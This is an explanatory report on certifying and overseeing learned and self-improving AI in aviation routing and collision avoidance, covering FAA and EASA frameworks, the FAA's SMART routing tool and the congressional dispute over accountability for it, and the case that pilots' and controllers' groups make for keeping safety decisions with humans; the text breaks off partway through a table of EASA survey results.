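# Self-improving AI in aircraft routing and safety: certification, oversight and responsibility when humans no longer understand the system

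## How flights are routed and kept apart, and what it means for the software to learn

Air traffic management means planning the paths of aircraft, keeping them a safe distance apart and bringing them to the runway in order. Computers have helped with it for decades, and autopilots have flown aircraft for even longer, both by following rules that engineers wrote. Aviation is now adopting machine learning, in which an automatic procedure uses large amounts of data to adjust a program until its outputs are good enough, without engineers writing the rules. Such software can perform better than hand-written software, and its makers can improve it whenever new data come in. It is also hard to explain, often even for the people who built it.

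That is awkward for aviation, because established safety methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of a design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, concedes this in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024. People disagree about what should happen when software changes faster than anyone can understand it, and about who is then responsible. Some would leave every safety decision to a person. Others would freeze the software before approving it, add a simpler system that takes over near the limits, or let the software decide wherever it does better than people. How good each option looks depends heavily on the software's job, since a poor route and a poor collision warning are very different mistakes.

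### Four jobs

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides collision prevention into three layers: strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance. Controlling the aircraft itself is a fourth job.

Strategic conflict management is mostly planning. Months to hours before departure, airlines set schedules and file routes, and traffic managers adjust them for weather and congestion. *US FAA Administrator* (2026), a news item from the aviation research firm CAPA, reports that FAA head Bryan Bedford called the present US arrangement "a free for all", in which airlines schedule as they like and the FAA and its controllers sort out the result. A bad plan wastes fuel and time but rarely kills anyone, because controllers and crews can still deviate from it. Routing tools, meaning software that recommends or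 chooses flight paths and schedules, are used for this planning. The FAA's SMART is one such tool, and the agency keeps it separate from the systems controllers use, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

Controllers separate aircraft during flight, working minutes ahead. They tell crews to turn, climb or change speed so that no two aircraft come closer than a set minimum, typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically for airliners at cruising height under radar. An error brings two aircraft too close together, usually with some time left to correct it.

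Collision avoidance covers the last minute or less. Equipment on board detects the other aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend, independently of the controller. The newest standard, ACAS X, uses risk models derived from machine learning. If this layer fails, the crew has little to rely on except seeing the other aircraft through the window. Flight control works even faster, turning commands into movements of the control surfaces many times a second, and a wrong output can cause a crash before anyone has time to react.

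Errors tend to be worse, and harder for a person to correct, in jobs that leave less time. A dispatcher can spend ten minutes questioning a route, but a pilot can't question each movement of the elevator. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, has warned that designers must respect the differences between ICAO's three layers. Each layer can catch what the one before it missed, but they protect less if they all share the same flaw. If a single learned program both planned the routes and separated the aircraft, one error in how it represented the traffic could affect both tasks. Even a tool that only plans routes can affect separation, because a plan that packs flights tightly gives controllers more conflicts to solve.

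Developers are working on nearly all of these jobs. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from November 2025, Waller, an official of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists flow management, the detection and resolution of conflicts between aircraft, camera-based landing, and systems that let drones detect and avoid obstacles. Approval lags well behind development. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, from July 2026, AI already supports many airline operations, but certification remains an obstacle for anything safety-critical. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) finds that it is still uncertain how to certify AI for flight control and collision avoidance with confidence.

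### Learned AI, learning AI and three ways to change

The FAA's main distinction is between learned AI and learning AI. Learned AI is trained before anyone relies on it and then stays fixed, so the same input always gives the same output, and engineers can examine the system before they release it. Learning AI keeps adjusting itself in operation, so the software may change over the course of a day. The FAA notes that nobody can qualify each version of such a system, so the safety evidence would have to concern the learning process itself.

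Learning in use is the most radical way for a system to change, and no approved aircraft equipment does it yet. A system that learns in use might pick up a false pattern, or one that held only during an unusual week, and become less safe than the version that passed the tests. EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning limits its guidance to models frozen at the time of approval. The FAA classes learning AI as a low-priority research topic, and in 2024 it expected the subject to stay at the earliest stage of readiness for more than three years.

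Frequent retraining is a more ordinary approach, in which the maker records data from service, trains a new version offline and releases it. The FAA's scheme already allows this if each new version goes through safety assurance, the work of showing that the risks are acceptable. This requirement limits how often new versions can appear. It is hard to say how common the practice is in aviation. Because so few learned systems are approved for critical work, it currently best suits ground software for planning and data analysis, where an update does not reopen an aircraft's certificate.

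AI tools can also write and test the updates. The FAA's roadmap mentions using AI to generate other AI models, and it makes research into language models that write software, test it and trace its requirements a high priority. The agency reasons that people also make mistakes in this work, and that a tool trained on the industry's standards might make fewer, though it might also invent material. In 2024 it hoped to demonstrate feasibility within three to six years. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes an early product, Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements and was a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026. A company remains responsible for its product however it produced the code and the paperwork, but these tools might change how quickly new versions reach the people who have to approve them.

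A self-improving system here means any system whose behaviour changes repeatedly through learning, whether in use or through successive retrained versions. The definition covers both because banning learning in use does not by itself slow change. A system retrained and released every week could change more in a year than one that learns in use but makes only small adjustments. The retrained system does have a checkpoint between versions, but that checkpoint is only as useful as the examination carried out there.

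### What "not understood" can mean

People who say that nobody understands a piece of learned software may mean any of several things, and the remedies differ.

They may mean that its designer cannot trace what it does back to what someone asked for. Conventional aviation software can be traced this way. A requirement that the aircraft warn its crew of high ground leads to a requirement for a warning computer, then to requirements for its software, then to the code, with tests at every stage. Machine learning makes this tracing impossible. The FAA's example is a large neural network, a program that does simple arithmetic with thousands of numerical weights. Training sets the weights, and no one can point to a weight and name the requirement it serves.

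This goes beyond complexity, which has long been part of aviation. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, calls a system complex when people find its operation or its failures "difficult to comprehend without the aid of analytical methods". No one person understands the whole of a modern airliner, but a team of specialists can use analysis to work out why a given part behaves as it does. For a model built from data, according to the FAA's roadmap, there may be nothing beyond the inputs and outputs to explain what goes on inside. A system is opaque in this sense when people can observe its outputs but cannot reconstruct the reasons for them.

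Pilots and controllers don't need to understand the system's weights, but they must be able to predict its behavior well enough to notice when it goes wrong. They can sometimes do this even when its designers can't explain how it works. A camera-based landing aid, for example, might be opaque to its makers but behave so regularly in clear weather that crews know exactly what to expect. Fully traceable software can still surprise a crew that has lost track of which mode it is in.

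After an accident, an investigator has to reconstruct why the system did what it did. EASA lists safety investigators among the people who need explanations, along with developers, certifiers and operational staff, and its guidance asks for data recording partly to help investigators. With learned AI, an investigator who has the recorded inputs and the right version can run the model again and get the same output. This establishes what happened but may not explain why. With learning AI, even rerunning the model could fail to reproduce the output, because the program keeps changing after the accident and someone would need to have saved its exact state at the time.

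### How regulators grade danger

Conventional safety assurance starts from the damage a failure would do. The FAA sorts aircraft system failures into five classes of severity and bases their permitted likelihood on the class. Each function then receives a design assurance level, which grades the rigour required from A (the strictest) to E.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Design assurance level |
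|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | Remote | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, such as a routine change of flight plan | May be probable | D |
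| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E |

Under the European rules for large aeroplanes, as the training company Sassofia (2024) restates them, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which means it may occur on average no more than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this limit by assuming that society accepts at most one fatal accident in ten million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) from all of an aircraft's systems together, and that a large aircraft has about 100 different failures that could cause one. Dividing the accepted risk equally among those failures gives each a limit of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

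Sassofia also explains that the failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the combined working lives of all aeroplanes of the type. A rough calculation shows that the numerical limit fits this description. If a thousand aeroplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 90 million hours, and a failure at the permitted limit has about a 9 percent chance of happening at least once in that time.

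Engineers never rely on the number alone. The principle underlying it, fail-safe design, requires them to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and to make sure that the failure is not catastrophic. The number has little direct use for software, because a program does not wear out as a pump does. It fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code. Regulators therefore ask for development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected such mistakes. They require more of it for higher grades. In a learned model, the mistake may be in the training data, which those methods were not designed to check.

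Both regulators have responded by starting at the low end of the scale. The FAA wants to gain experience with functions whose failure would have minor effects before it moves up. EASA said in its 2024 paper that it would at first accept learned components only below the top two grades, and only at level D if the training data had no labels to check the answers against. In Europe, software for air traffic services has its own scale, the software assurance level, and the same caution applies there.

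### Who answers today

The pilot in command has the final say over the aircraft and may refuse a route or, in an emergency, depart from an instruction. Controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The operator, normally an airline, is responsible for planning the flight, training the crew and maintaining the aircraft. In the United States, an airline's dispatcher shares responsibility for the flight plan with the captain. The manufacturer is responsible for the design and for showing that it meets the rules, and the regulator is responsible for approving the design and overseeing it afterwards. In the United States, the FAA both regulates aviation and runs the air traffic service.

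Automation moves duties around within this group. The FAA holds that when a system takes over a task from people, responsibility shifts from the human operator towards the system's designer, not to the system itself. The roadmap avoids even calling AI a co-pilot, because such language makes it unclear who must keep the flight safe. It states that AI "is not accountable for anything" and that its designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law puts the duty elsewhere.

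"Responsibility" can mean at least four things here. Someone or something performs the task. Someone has authority, the power to decide and to overrule. Someone has answerability, the duty to explain and justify what was done, and someone has liability, the legal duty to pay for harm or face punishment for it.

Suppose an airline buys an opaque routing tool. The tool proposes a path close to a line of storms, the dispatcher and the captain accept it, and turbulence injures several passengers. Responsibility has "passed to the AI" only in the sense that the software chose the path. The dispatcher and the captain had the authority to reject it. When investigators ask why the tool preferred that path, the dispatcher can say only that it looked reasonable, so they ask the vendor's engineers, who may not know either. The passengers claim compensation from the airline.

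### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how authority is divided between the system and its user. The 2024 concept paper set out Levels 1A to 3B. A paper that EASA (2026) presented in September to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities adds a Level 0 below them.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | No direct user |
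| 1A | Helps a person take in and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Decides or acts automatically under a person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts automatically under a person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; a person can step in when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None |

A program that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend is at Level 1B, and a tool that only recommends routes seems to belong there too. Software that sets up the aircraft for landing once the pilot has decided to land is at 2A. EASA's example for 2B is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a single human pilot and can renegotiate who does what. A system in which one person watches over a fleet of drones and ends a flight when an alarm sounds is at 3A.

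The level does not measure how dangerous a system is, which the assurance grades do, or how well people understand it. A Level 1B adviser can be as opaque as a Level 3B machine. A user's "full" authority may also mean little in practice if the user cannot judge the advice, and EASA's September paper warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

EASA considers that accountability stays where it is today for Levels 1 and 2. Its first proposed rules, published in November 2025, cover such systems, and by September 2026 the agency had not yet responded to public comments on them. Level 3 is less settled. In June, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on a new version of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to operations where the human user is remote or absent. The September paper suggests questions for authorities to ask anyone seeking approval for an AI system. It includes the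 question of who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but does not answer it.

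## The FAA's SMART routing tool and the dispute over who is accountable for it

Since September 2026, members of the US Congress have been asking the FAA who is accountable for SMART, a routing tool the agency now uses across the country. SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, predicts where traffic will become congested and recommends changes to routes and departure times before flights leave. The FAA says people make every decision. Critics say they have seen no test results, and they want to know who would be responsible if a person accepted a bad recommendation.

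### The contract and the airline software behind it

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford led the project personally, according to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication. Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence competed for the contract, and Air Space Intelligence, a relatively small Boston firm, won it in June 2026. The 12-year contract is worth nearly $876 million, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

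The money pays for two products, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) and SMART. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the official announcement of the award, describes FMDS as the new backbone of the FAA's Command Center, the office that balances the number of flights nationwide against the capacity of airports and airspace. FMDS will replace a decades-old system. SMART is an addition to FMDS that uses its data to coordinate schedules and flight paths before departure. SMART came into use first because, as Bedford later told Congress, the FAA could test it with airlines while FMDS was still in development.

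Air Space Intelligence had already built similar software for airlines. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers use the company's Flyways AI, and its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, calls the technology commercially proven. The airlines' use of Flyways is evidence that the company can forecast weather and traffic well enough for them to pay for the result. It is weaker evidence about SMART, because a dispatcher plans flights for one airline, while SMART has to balance the flights of all airlines. A poor suggestion from Flyways might make one flight burn extra fuel, but a poor one from SMART could send several airlines' flights into the same crowded airspace.

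### How a recommendation reaches a flight

SMART draws on about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, flight paths, weather, winds, turbulence, runway closures, airport capacity, the number of controllers on duty and, according to MeriTalk, air traffic control communications. The software uses these data to predict how much traffic each part of the airspace will have to handle and where demand will exceed capacity, then recommends a different route or departure time for some flights. Daleo reported in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that officials hoped to predict conditions up to six months in advance, and that the first demonstration would concentrate on airspace at 24,000 feet and above.

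Bedford has given one example of what he hopes SMART can do. A storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport in Washington had to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around the storm. His claim is about what the tool might have done and isn't a test result.

Several groups of people handle a recommendation before it affects a flight. Ryan (2026) describes the sequence in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center sends them to individual air traffic control facilities, where managers decide whether to put them into effect. Controllers still keep the aircraft apart. The FAA's two-page fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and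 Trajectories (SMART)*, calls the tool a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. Bedford says that it runs separately from the equipment in towers and in the en route centres that handle aircraft between airports.

At a hearing in December, Bedford described a more direct use, saying that airlines were trying SMART to find better routes for the flight plans they submit to the FAA. Both accounts can be true, but the FAA makes the decision when a facility manager adopts a recommendation, while the airline's dispatcher and captain make it when the airline files a route that SMART suggested.

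### Whether SMART keeps learning

Neither the FAA nor Air Space Intelligence appears to have said publicly whether anyone retrains SMART's models on operational data, or who would have to approve a new version. According to the FAA fact sheet, SMART continuously updates its forecasts as conditions change during the day. A fixed model would also do this when it received new weather data, so the updates don't show that SMART's models are learning.

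The software seems certain to change over a 12-year contract, and the FAA has said it will add functions as it tests the platform. If the company also retrains the models regularly, SMART is a self-improving system, and a validation done in autumn 2026 would apply only to the versions in use then. House Democrats have asked the FAA which AI models SMART uses and how the agency checked their accuracy, but their published questions don't cover retraining or the approval of later versions.

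### The Washington launch and the first objections

The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for traffic around three Washington-area airports, Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington International. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, promised to introduce it slowly and said that travellers might not notice a difference by Christmas. The FAA planned to evaluate the tool for 90 days before using it more widely.

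Duffy and the company both stressed that the software controls nothing. Duffy has called it "dumb AI", according to the broadcaster CNA. Buckendorf told an interviewer that the AI does the computation and the human operator is "the decider". He was referring to traffic managers, who plan overall traffic flow and do not talk to pilots. He also argued that these managers have poorer forecasting tools than the map apps on their phones, so refusing better software has drawbacks too. Bedford later illustrated the congestion that SMART is supposed to relieve by telling Congress that a flight from Atlanta to New York takes almost 40 minutes longer than it did 20 years ago.

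The large airlines supported the project in public. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* reports that their trade association, Airlines for America, called it one of the boldest FAA initiatives in decades, and that United Airlines' chief executive, Scott Kirby, said it would reduce delays more than anything else in that time if it worked as hoped. The airlines seem to have had more doubts in private. In a letter to the FAA, House Democrats cited a Politico report that the airlines were alarmed at the pace of the launch. Industry officials said in that report that the tool was not ready to transform flight operations immediately. The airlines also have an interest in who controls the schedule, which Bedford wants the FAA to manage.

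The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it could not judge how SMART would affect controllers because it had not been involved in the tool's design, testing or implementation, according to WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Dave Riley, a former controller with more than 20 years at the FAA, was less worried about safety because controllers would still separate the aircraft. He thought the agency was overstating the benefits and that the tool would do little about the shortage of controllers.

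Accounts differ on whether SMART is meant to improve safety. FedScoop reported that the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. Airlines for America praised its potential to strengthen safety, and the FAA states in its fact sheet that SMART helps controllers keep aircraft safely separated. The FAA's case for introducing the tool quickly is stronger if SMART affects only efficiency. If it helps controllers separate aircraft, it could presumably also hinder them, and the agency would need evidence that it does not.

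### What Congress asked in October

On 9 October more than two dozen House Democrats asked Duffy and Bedford to pause SMART. In their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they cited the midair collision near Reagan National that killed 67 people in January 2025 and objected to trying new software in that airspace. They had heard from several sources that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all.

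The lawmakers asked who had approved SMART for operational use, whether the FAA had skipped any safety reviews, and how the tool performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked how much weight staff should give a recommendation, whether staff can override one after a facility's managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records the override. Representative April McClain Delaney of Maryland, who led the letter, asked the FAA to "explain who is accountable when something goes wrong", as quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

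Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate both SMART and FMDS. They wanted it to examine the FAA's safety risk assessments, its plans for testing and certifying the systems, and whether it had set measurable standards for safety and reliability. They also feared that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". This worry may be misplaced, because hallucination, or inventing material, is mainly a fault of language models, and the FAA describes SMART as predictive AI. A forecasting model can still assign a high probability to a wrong storm forecast, and outsiders can't tell which faults to look for until the FAA says what kind of models it uses.

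Some critics opposed SMART less strongly than others. On the day of the launch, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, whose district includes Reagan National, demanded its immediate suspension. A conversation with Bedford eased some of his concerns, but he still signed the October letter and asked for independently verified testing.

### Nationwide after 50 days

The FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centres on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day evaluation that was due to end on 20 December. Bedford later explained that airlines and others in the industry had asked to try the tool on routes outside the Washington area. Those requests were a reasonable motive for a wider trial, but they do not show that the first trial had succeeded.

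The FAA published its first results with the announcement. SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights since 21 September, fewer than four a day, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. The total saving was about 30 hours of flying and a little over 14,000 gallons. Each saving depends on an estimate of how long the original route would have taken. The figures leave out how often staff rejected a recommendation, whether the changes delayed other flights, and whether controllers' work became easier or harder. They measure efficiency rather than safety, and 180 flights would be far too few to reveal a rare danger.

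On 13 November, three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Airlines cancelled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. AVweb reports that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause, saying the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

Bedford's later account of the failure supports this. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), a technician for the contractor L3Harris was trying to install new communications equipment in Arkansas, after a first attempt had failed in October. The technician did not know that the main fibre optic line had a fault, and forced the change through. This flooded a backup copper line with signals and overwhelmed the network. L3Harris attributed the failure to an incompatibility between two types of router,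 made worse by a recent upgrade of the line, but its explanation does not involve SMART either.

However, keeping the two computer systems separate does not protect controllers from a bad plan, because the extra flights would still appear on their screens.

### The November letter and the December hearing

On 24 November, 24 House Democrats led by Representative Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, wrote again. They said they had still received no substantive information proving that the FAA had properly validated SMART before expanding it. They asked for the data behind the decision and the backup plans in case SMART failed, and wanted answers by 30 November. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

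Bedford appeared before the House aviation subcommittee on 1 December. MeriTalk reports that he said the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines. The agency was already using the tool nationwide. Representative Hank Johnson of Georgia asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the FAA had placed a safety officer in the project and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmarks. Johnson feared that the agency was beginning to "confuse speed with progress", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026).

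Larsen doubted the assurance that SMART leaves controllers' procedures unchanged. If that were true, he said, the main aviation unions would be saying so, and Congress was hearing the opposite from them. His account goes further than the controllers' union did in September, when it said only that it couldn't judge. The FAA has not produced the evidence that would settle the matter, though a tool limited to planning should be one of the easier kinds to evaluate.

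### Which safety process applied

The FAA roadmap on AI safety does not govern SMART, because it excludes the use of AI for "the efficient use of airspace" from its scope. It does so because it is mainly about equipment on aircraft, and the agency was preparing a separate AI strategy for its other activities. As a result of this exclusion, the roadmap's requirement to put each new version of a learned system through safety assurance does not automatically extend to a routing tool on the ground.

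Air traffic systems normally go through a different process, the safety management system of the Air Traffic Organization, which is the branch of the FAA that runs the air traffic service. The FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026) instructs employees and contractors in how to identify hazards and reduce risks in US airspace. In the October letter, the lawmakers asked whether SMART had either a signed safety risk management document or an in-service decision (the formal approval to begin operational use), both of which come from this kind of review. They also asked whether the Air Traffic Organization or the department's political leadership had chosen the launch date. The FAA has not publicly answered, so it is unclear how far it followed its usual process.

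A government-wide rule may also apply. A memorandum from the White House budget office classifies AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact, a category that requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and adequate training for operators. The lawmakers argue that if the FAA regards SMART as a planning aid outside that category, it must give them a written determination.

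An aircraft manufacturer has to convince the FAA that its product is safe, but with SMART the FAA judges a tool that it commissioned and uses. The agency may judge it conscientiously, but nobody outside the agency has yet been able to check, which is the best argument for the GAO audit. The request for the audit set no deadline.

### Who would answer for a bad recommendation

The FAA says a human always decides. That establishes who has authority, but McClain Delaney's question is about who is answerable for the decision. A facility manager may be no better able than an airline dispatcher to explain an opaque tool's choice, and may not know how closely the specialists in Washington examined it. Each office could also assume that another had checked it. Records of who accepted a recommendation, and why, would make it much easier to assign responsibility afterwards, so the lawmakers' questions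 about logging overrides are more important than they might seem.

AVweb reports that the lawmakers also asked how the FAA would assign responsibility if a recommendation contributed to a safety incident. The agency has given no public answer, and its announcement of the contract does not mention what Air Space Intelligence would be liable for.

Accountability can be hard to settle even without AI, as it was in the argument over the ground stop. Investigators could identify the technician, the contractor and the faulty line, yet L3Harris and Bedford emphasised different causes, and Democrats accused Bedford of failing to take responsibility. He told them that the system had been broken for 25 years and this was "all of our fault".

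## The case for keeping every safety decision human and opaque systems out

A facility manager can reject a recommendation from SMART but may have no good way to judge it. The organisations that represent pilots and controllers want to prevent this situation throughout aviation. They would let AI inform a safety decision but never make one, and would keep opaque systems out of safety-related work.

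### What pilots, controllers and dispatchers want

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) represents pilots in Europe, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) represents them worldwide. In their joint position paper of December 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, they say AI systems should offer pilots options, never a fixed outcome, and show how the options were selected and the level of confidence in them. The pilot should choose one option or none, start any action, and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. They consider black-box systems unsuitable on board aircraft and in safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance.

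In 2026 ECA applied this view to EASA's first proposed AI rules. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes ECA as saying humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warning against rules that might give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. On EASA's scale, ECA's position would allow Levels 1A and 1B, and perhaps 2A, but rule out Level 2B and above, where the user no longer has full authority.

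The controllers' federation, IFATCA, sets out its formal AI policy in the 2024 edition of its manual, which it quotes in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025). Under the policy, AI should only support controllers' decisions and must not replace them. Controllers should always be able to manage their airspace safely if the tools fail. Their responsibility should shrink as automation increases and their ability to intervene decreases. At an industry conference in May 2026, Marc Baumgartner, the federation's coordinator for EASA matters, said that liability has to be settled before anyone certifies the tools (IFATCA, 2026).

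Flight dispatchers have made the same demands for routing. Their international federation, IFALDA, asks in *Global Standardization of Operational Control in the Era of AI* (2025) for a tested human override in every safety-critical dispatch function and for certified people to keep final authority.

### The argument from refusal

The argument starts from the premise that captains who must answer for a route must be able to refuse it, or they will take the blame for someone else's choice. Pilots have pressed this point without any AI involved. Reuters' *Airline pilots must be given final say on flying in war zones* (2026) reports that IFALPA demanded a "final and non-negotiable" right to refuse flights over or within conflict zones, free from commercial pressure, while the Iran war was reshaping airspace across the Middle East. A routing tool that weighs fuel and delay against danger could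 put similar pressure on a captain, and perhaps nobody could explain how it had weighed them.

A formal right to refuse can also be too risky to use. IFATCA expects that a controller who disregarded a recommendation that seemed wrong would be liable if two aircraft then came too close. Yet under the federation's policy, a controller is not responsible when following an automated system's advisory leads to the same result. Controllers who expected to be treated this way would have a reason to accept doubtful advice. The federation therefore wants them to be free not to use an AI tool until liability is settled. ECA and IFALPA similarly worry that pilots who share decisions with an AI system may act to shift liability rather than to achieve the best outcome.

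A person can meaningfully refuse advice only if they can judge the grounds for it. Otherwise, they can only accept all of it or reject some of it by guesswork. Judging also takes time, and IFALDA describes operations in which one person oversees hundreds of flights a day. With 300 flights in a ten-hour shift, a dispatcher would have two minutes for each.

On this argument, controllers lose the ability to refuse an opaque system's proposals because they cannot see the reasons for them, yet they remain accountable for the results. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) concludes that controllers cannot reasonably be held fully accountable for the errors of opaque automation whose design and validation they cannot influence. The federation's 2025 paper says controllers want reasons they can use at work, such as which aircraft a proposed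 turn is meant to avoid, rather than training in a machine's programming.

A dispatcher can check a proposed route against the weather, the fuel and the closed airspace without knowing why the tool chose it. This weakens the case for excluding opaque systems, which assumes that people cannot judge advice unless they know the reasons for it. The check can show that a route is acceptable, but it helps less when the tool proposes an odd detour, because the dispatcher cannot tell whether the software has made an error or detected a hazard that people missed. The case is therefore strongest for unusual advice and for jobs that leave no time for an independent check.

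### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin of Duke University reached a similar conclusion from work on criminal justice, medicine and electricity supply. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the usual remedy for opacity, which is to build a simpler model that imitates the first and call it an explanation. The imitation must be wrong in some cases, since a perfect one would make the original unnecessary, and users cannot know which cases those are. An imitation that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time misdescribes one case in ten. Even when the two agree, they may use different information. A model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record might come with an "explanation" based on race, because race is correlated with both.

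Rudin would design models from the start so that people can follow them. She would restrict their form, for example by using only a few variables or by requiring the output to rise whenever a certain input rises. The right restriction depends on the field, so she offers no single definition of such a model.

Rudin calls it a myth that simpler models are less accurate on structured data, meaning tables of quantities that have a clear meaning. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 factors, and she reports that three rules based on age and past crimes are just as accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed faults in the data that the team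 could then correct. Rudin allows that some high-stakes task might need a black box, though she had not met such a task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) likewise doubts that a black box is ever necessary.

One of her points applies especially well to dispatchers. The COMPAS score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who does not know this cannot adjust the score sensibly. Similarly, if a pilot reports severe turbulence and the routing tool does not show whether it has already included that report, the dispatcher may count it twice or not at all.

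### How far it carries over to routing and collision avoidance

Much routing data, such as winds, fuel burn and the number of aircraft in each sector, is the kind Rudin has in mind. Predicting whether a sector will exceed its capacity is also close to the problems she studied. Choosing routes for many flights together is harder because each choice affects the others, and a plan can be difficult to follow even when the people who made it know every rule behind it.

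In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two programs handle simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and plans only its next instruction, while Falcon works out the best plans for an aircraft and all the traffic that affects it at once. The controllers valued Falcon's complete plans but found Hawk easier to interpret. Even Hawk baffled them when it kept steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. These findings are preliminary and concern separation, but a national routing tool must coordinate far more flights than there are in one sector, so its plans may be even harder to interpret.

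Researchers can build software that keeps aircraft separated and lets people trace the reasons for its decisions. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, which picks a strategy for each conflict from a ranked library and stores its choices so that a controller can replay them step by step. For agents that learn by trial and error, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) suggests simple models such as decision trees, though it also describes several obstacles to making such agents explainable.

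Collision avoidance fits the argument less well. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes how engineers developed the ACAS X family. They model an encounter as a series of situations, in which each possible advisory changes how likely the next situations are. An optimisation procedure then scores each advisory in each situation, and the scores fill an enormous table. Julian trained neural networks to approximate the table while keeping the advisories in the right order of preference. This cut the storage needed by a factor of 1,000, enough for the networks to run on existing aircraft computers, and improved safety and efficiency in simulations.

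An engineer can look up any entry in the table and trace it to the assumptions behind it, so Rudin's reasoning might seem to favour the table. That traceability helps designers and investigators, though no one could understand the table as a whole. It does almost nothing for the pilot's ability to refuse, because a pilot with seconds to respond can use neither the table nor an explanation of the network. Existing rules already have crews follow a collision alert over a controller's instruction.

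### What aviation professionals told EASA

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey of how people in the industry feel about such systems. The survey ran for three weeks, closed in January 2024 and had 231 valid respondents. About 80 percent were men, 78 percent had long experience, and 76 percent worked directly with AI. They read eight hypothetical scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The combined score for each scenario is the average of the three ratings.

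| Scenario | Combined score (1–7) |
|---|---|
| AI assigns airlines to airport terminals | 4.88 |
| AI works in a team with a human | 4.71 |
| AI assigns crew to flights using personal data | 4.56 |
| AI supports pilots in a go-around (abandoning a landing) and can start one itself | 4.46 |
| AI recognises speech in voice communications | 4.43 |
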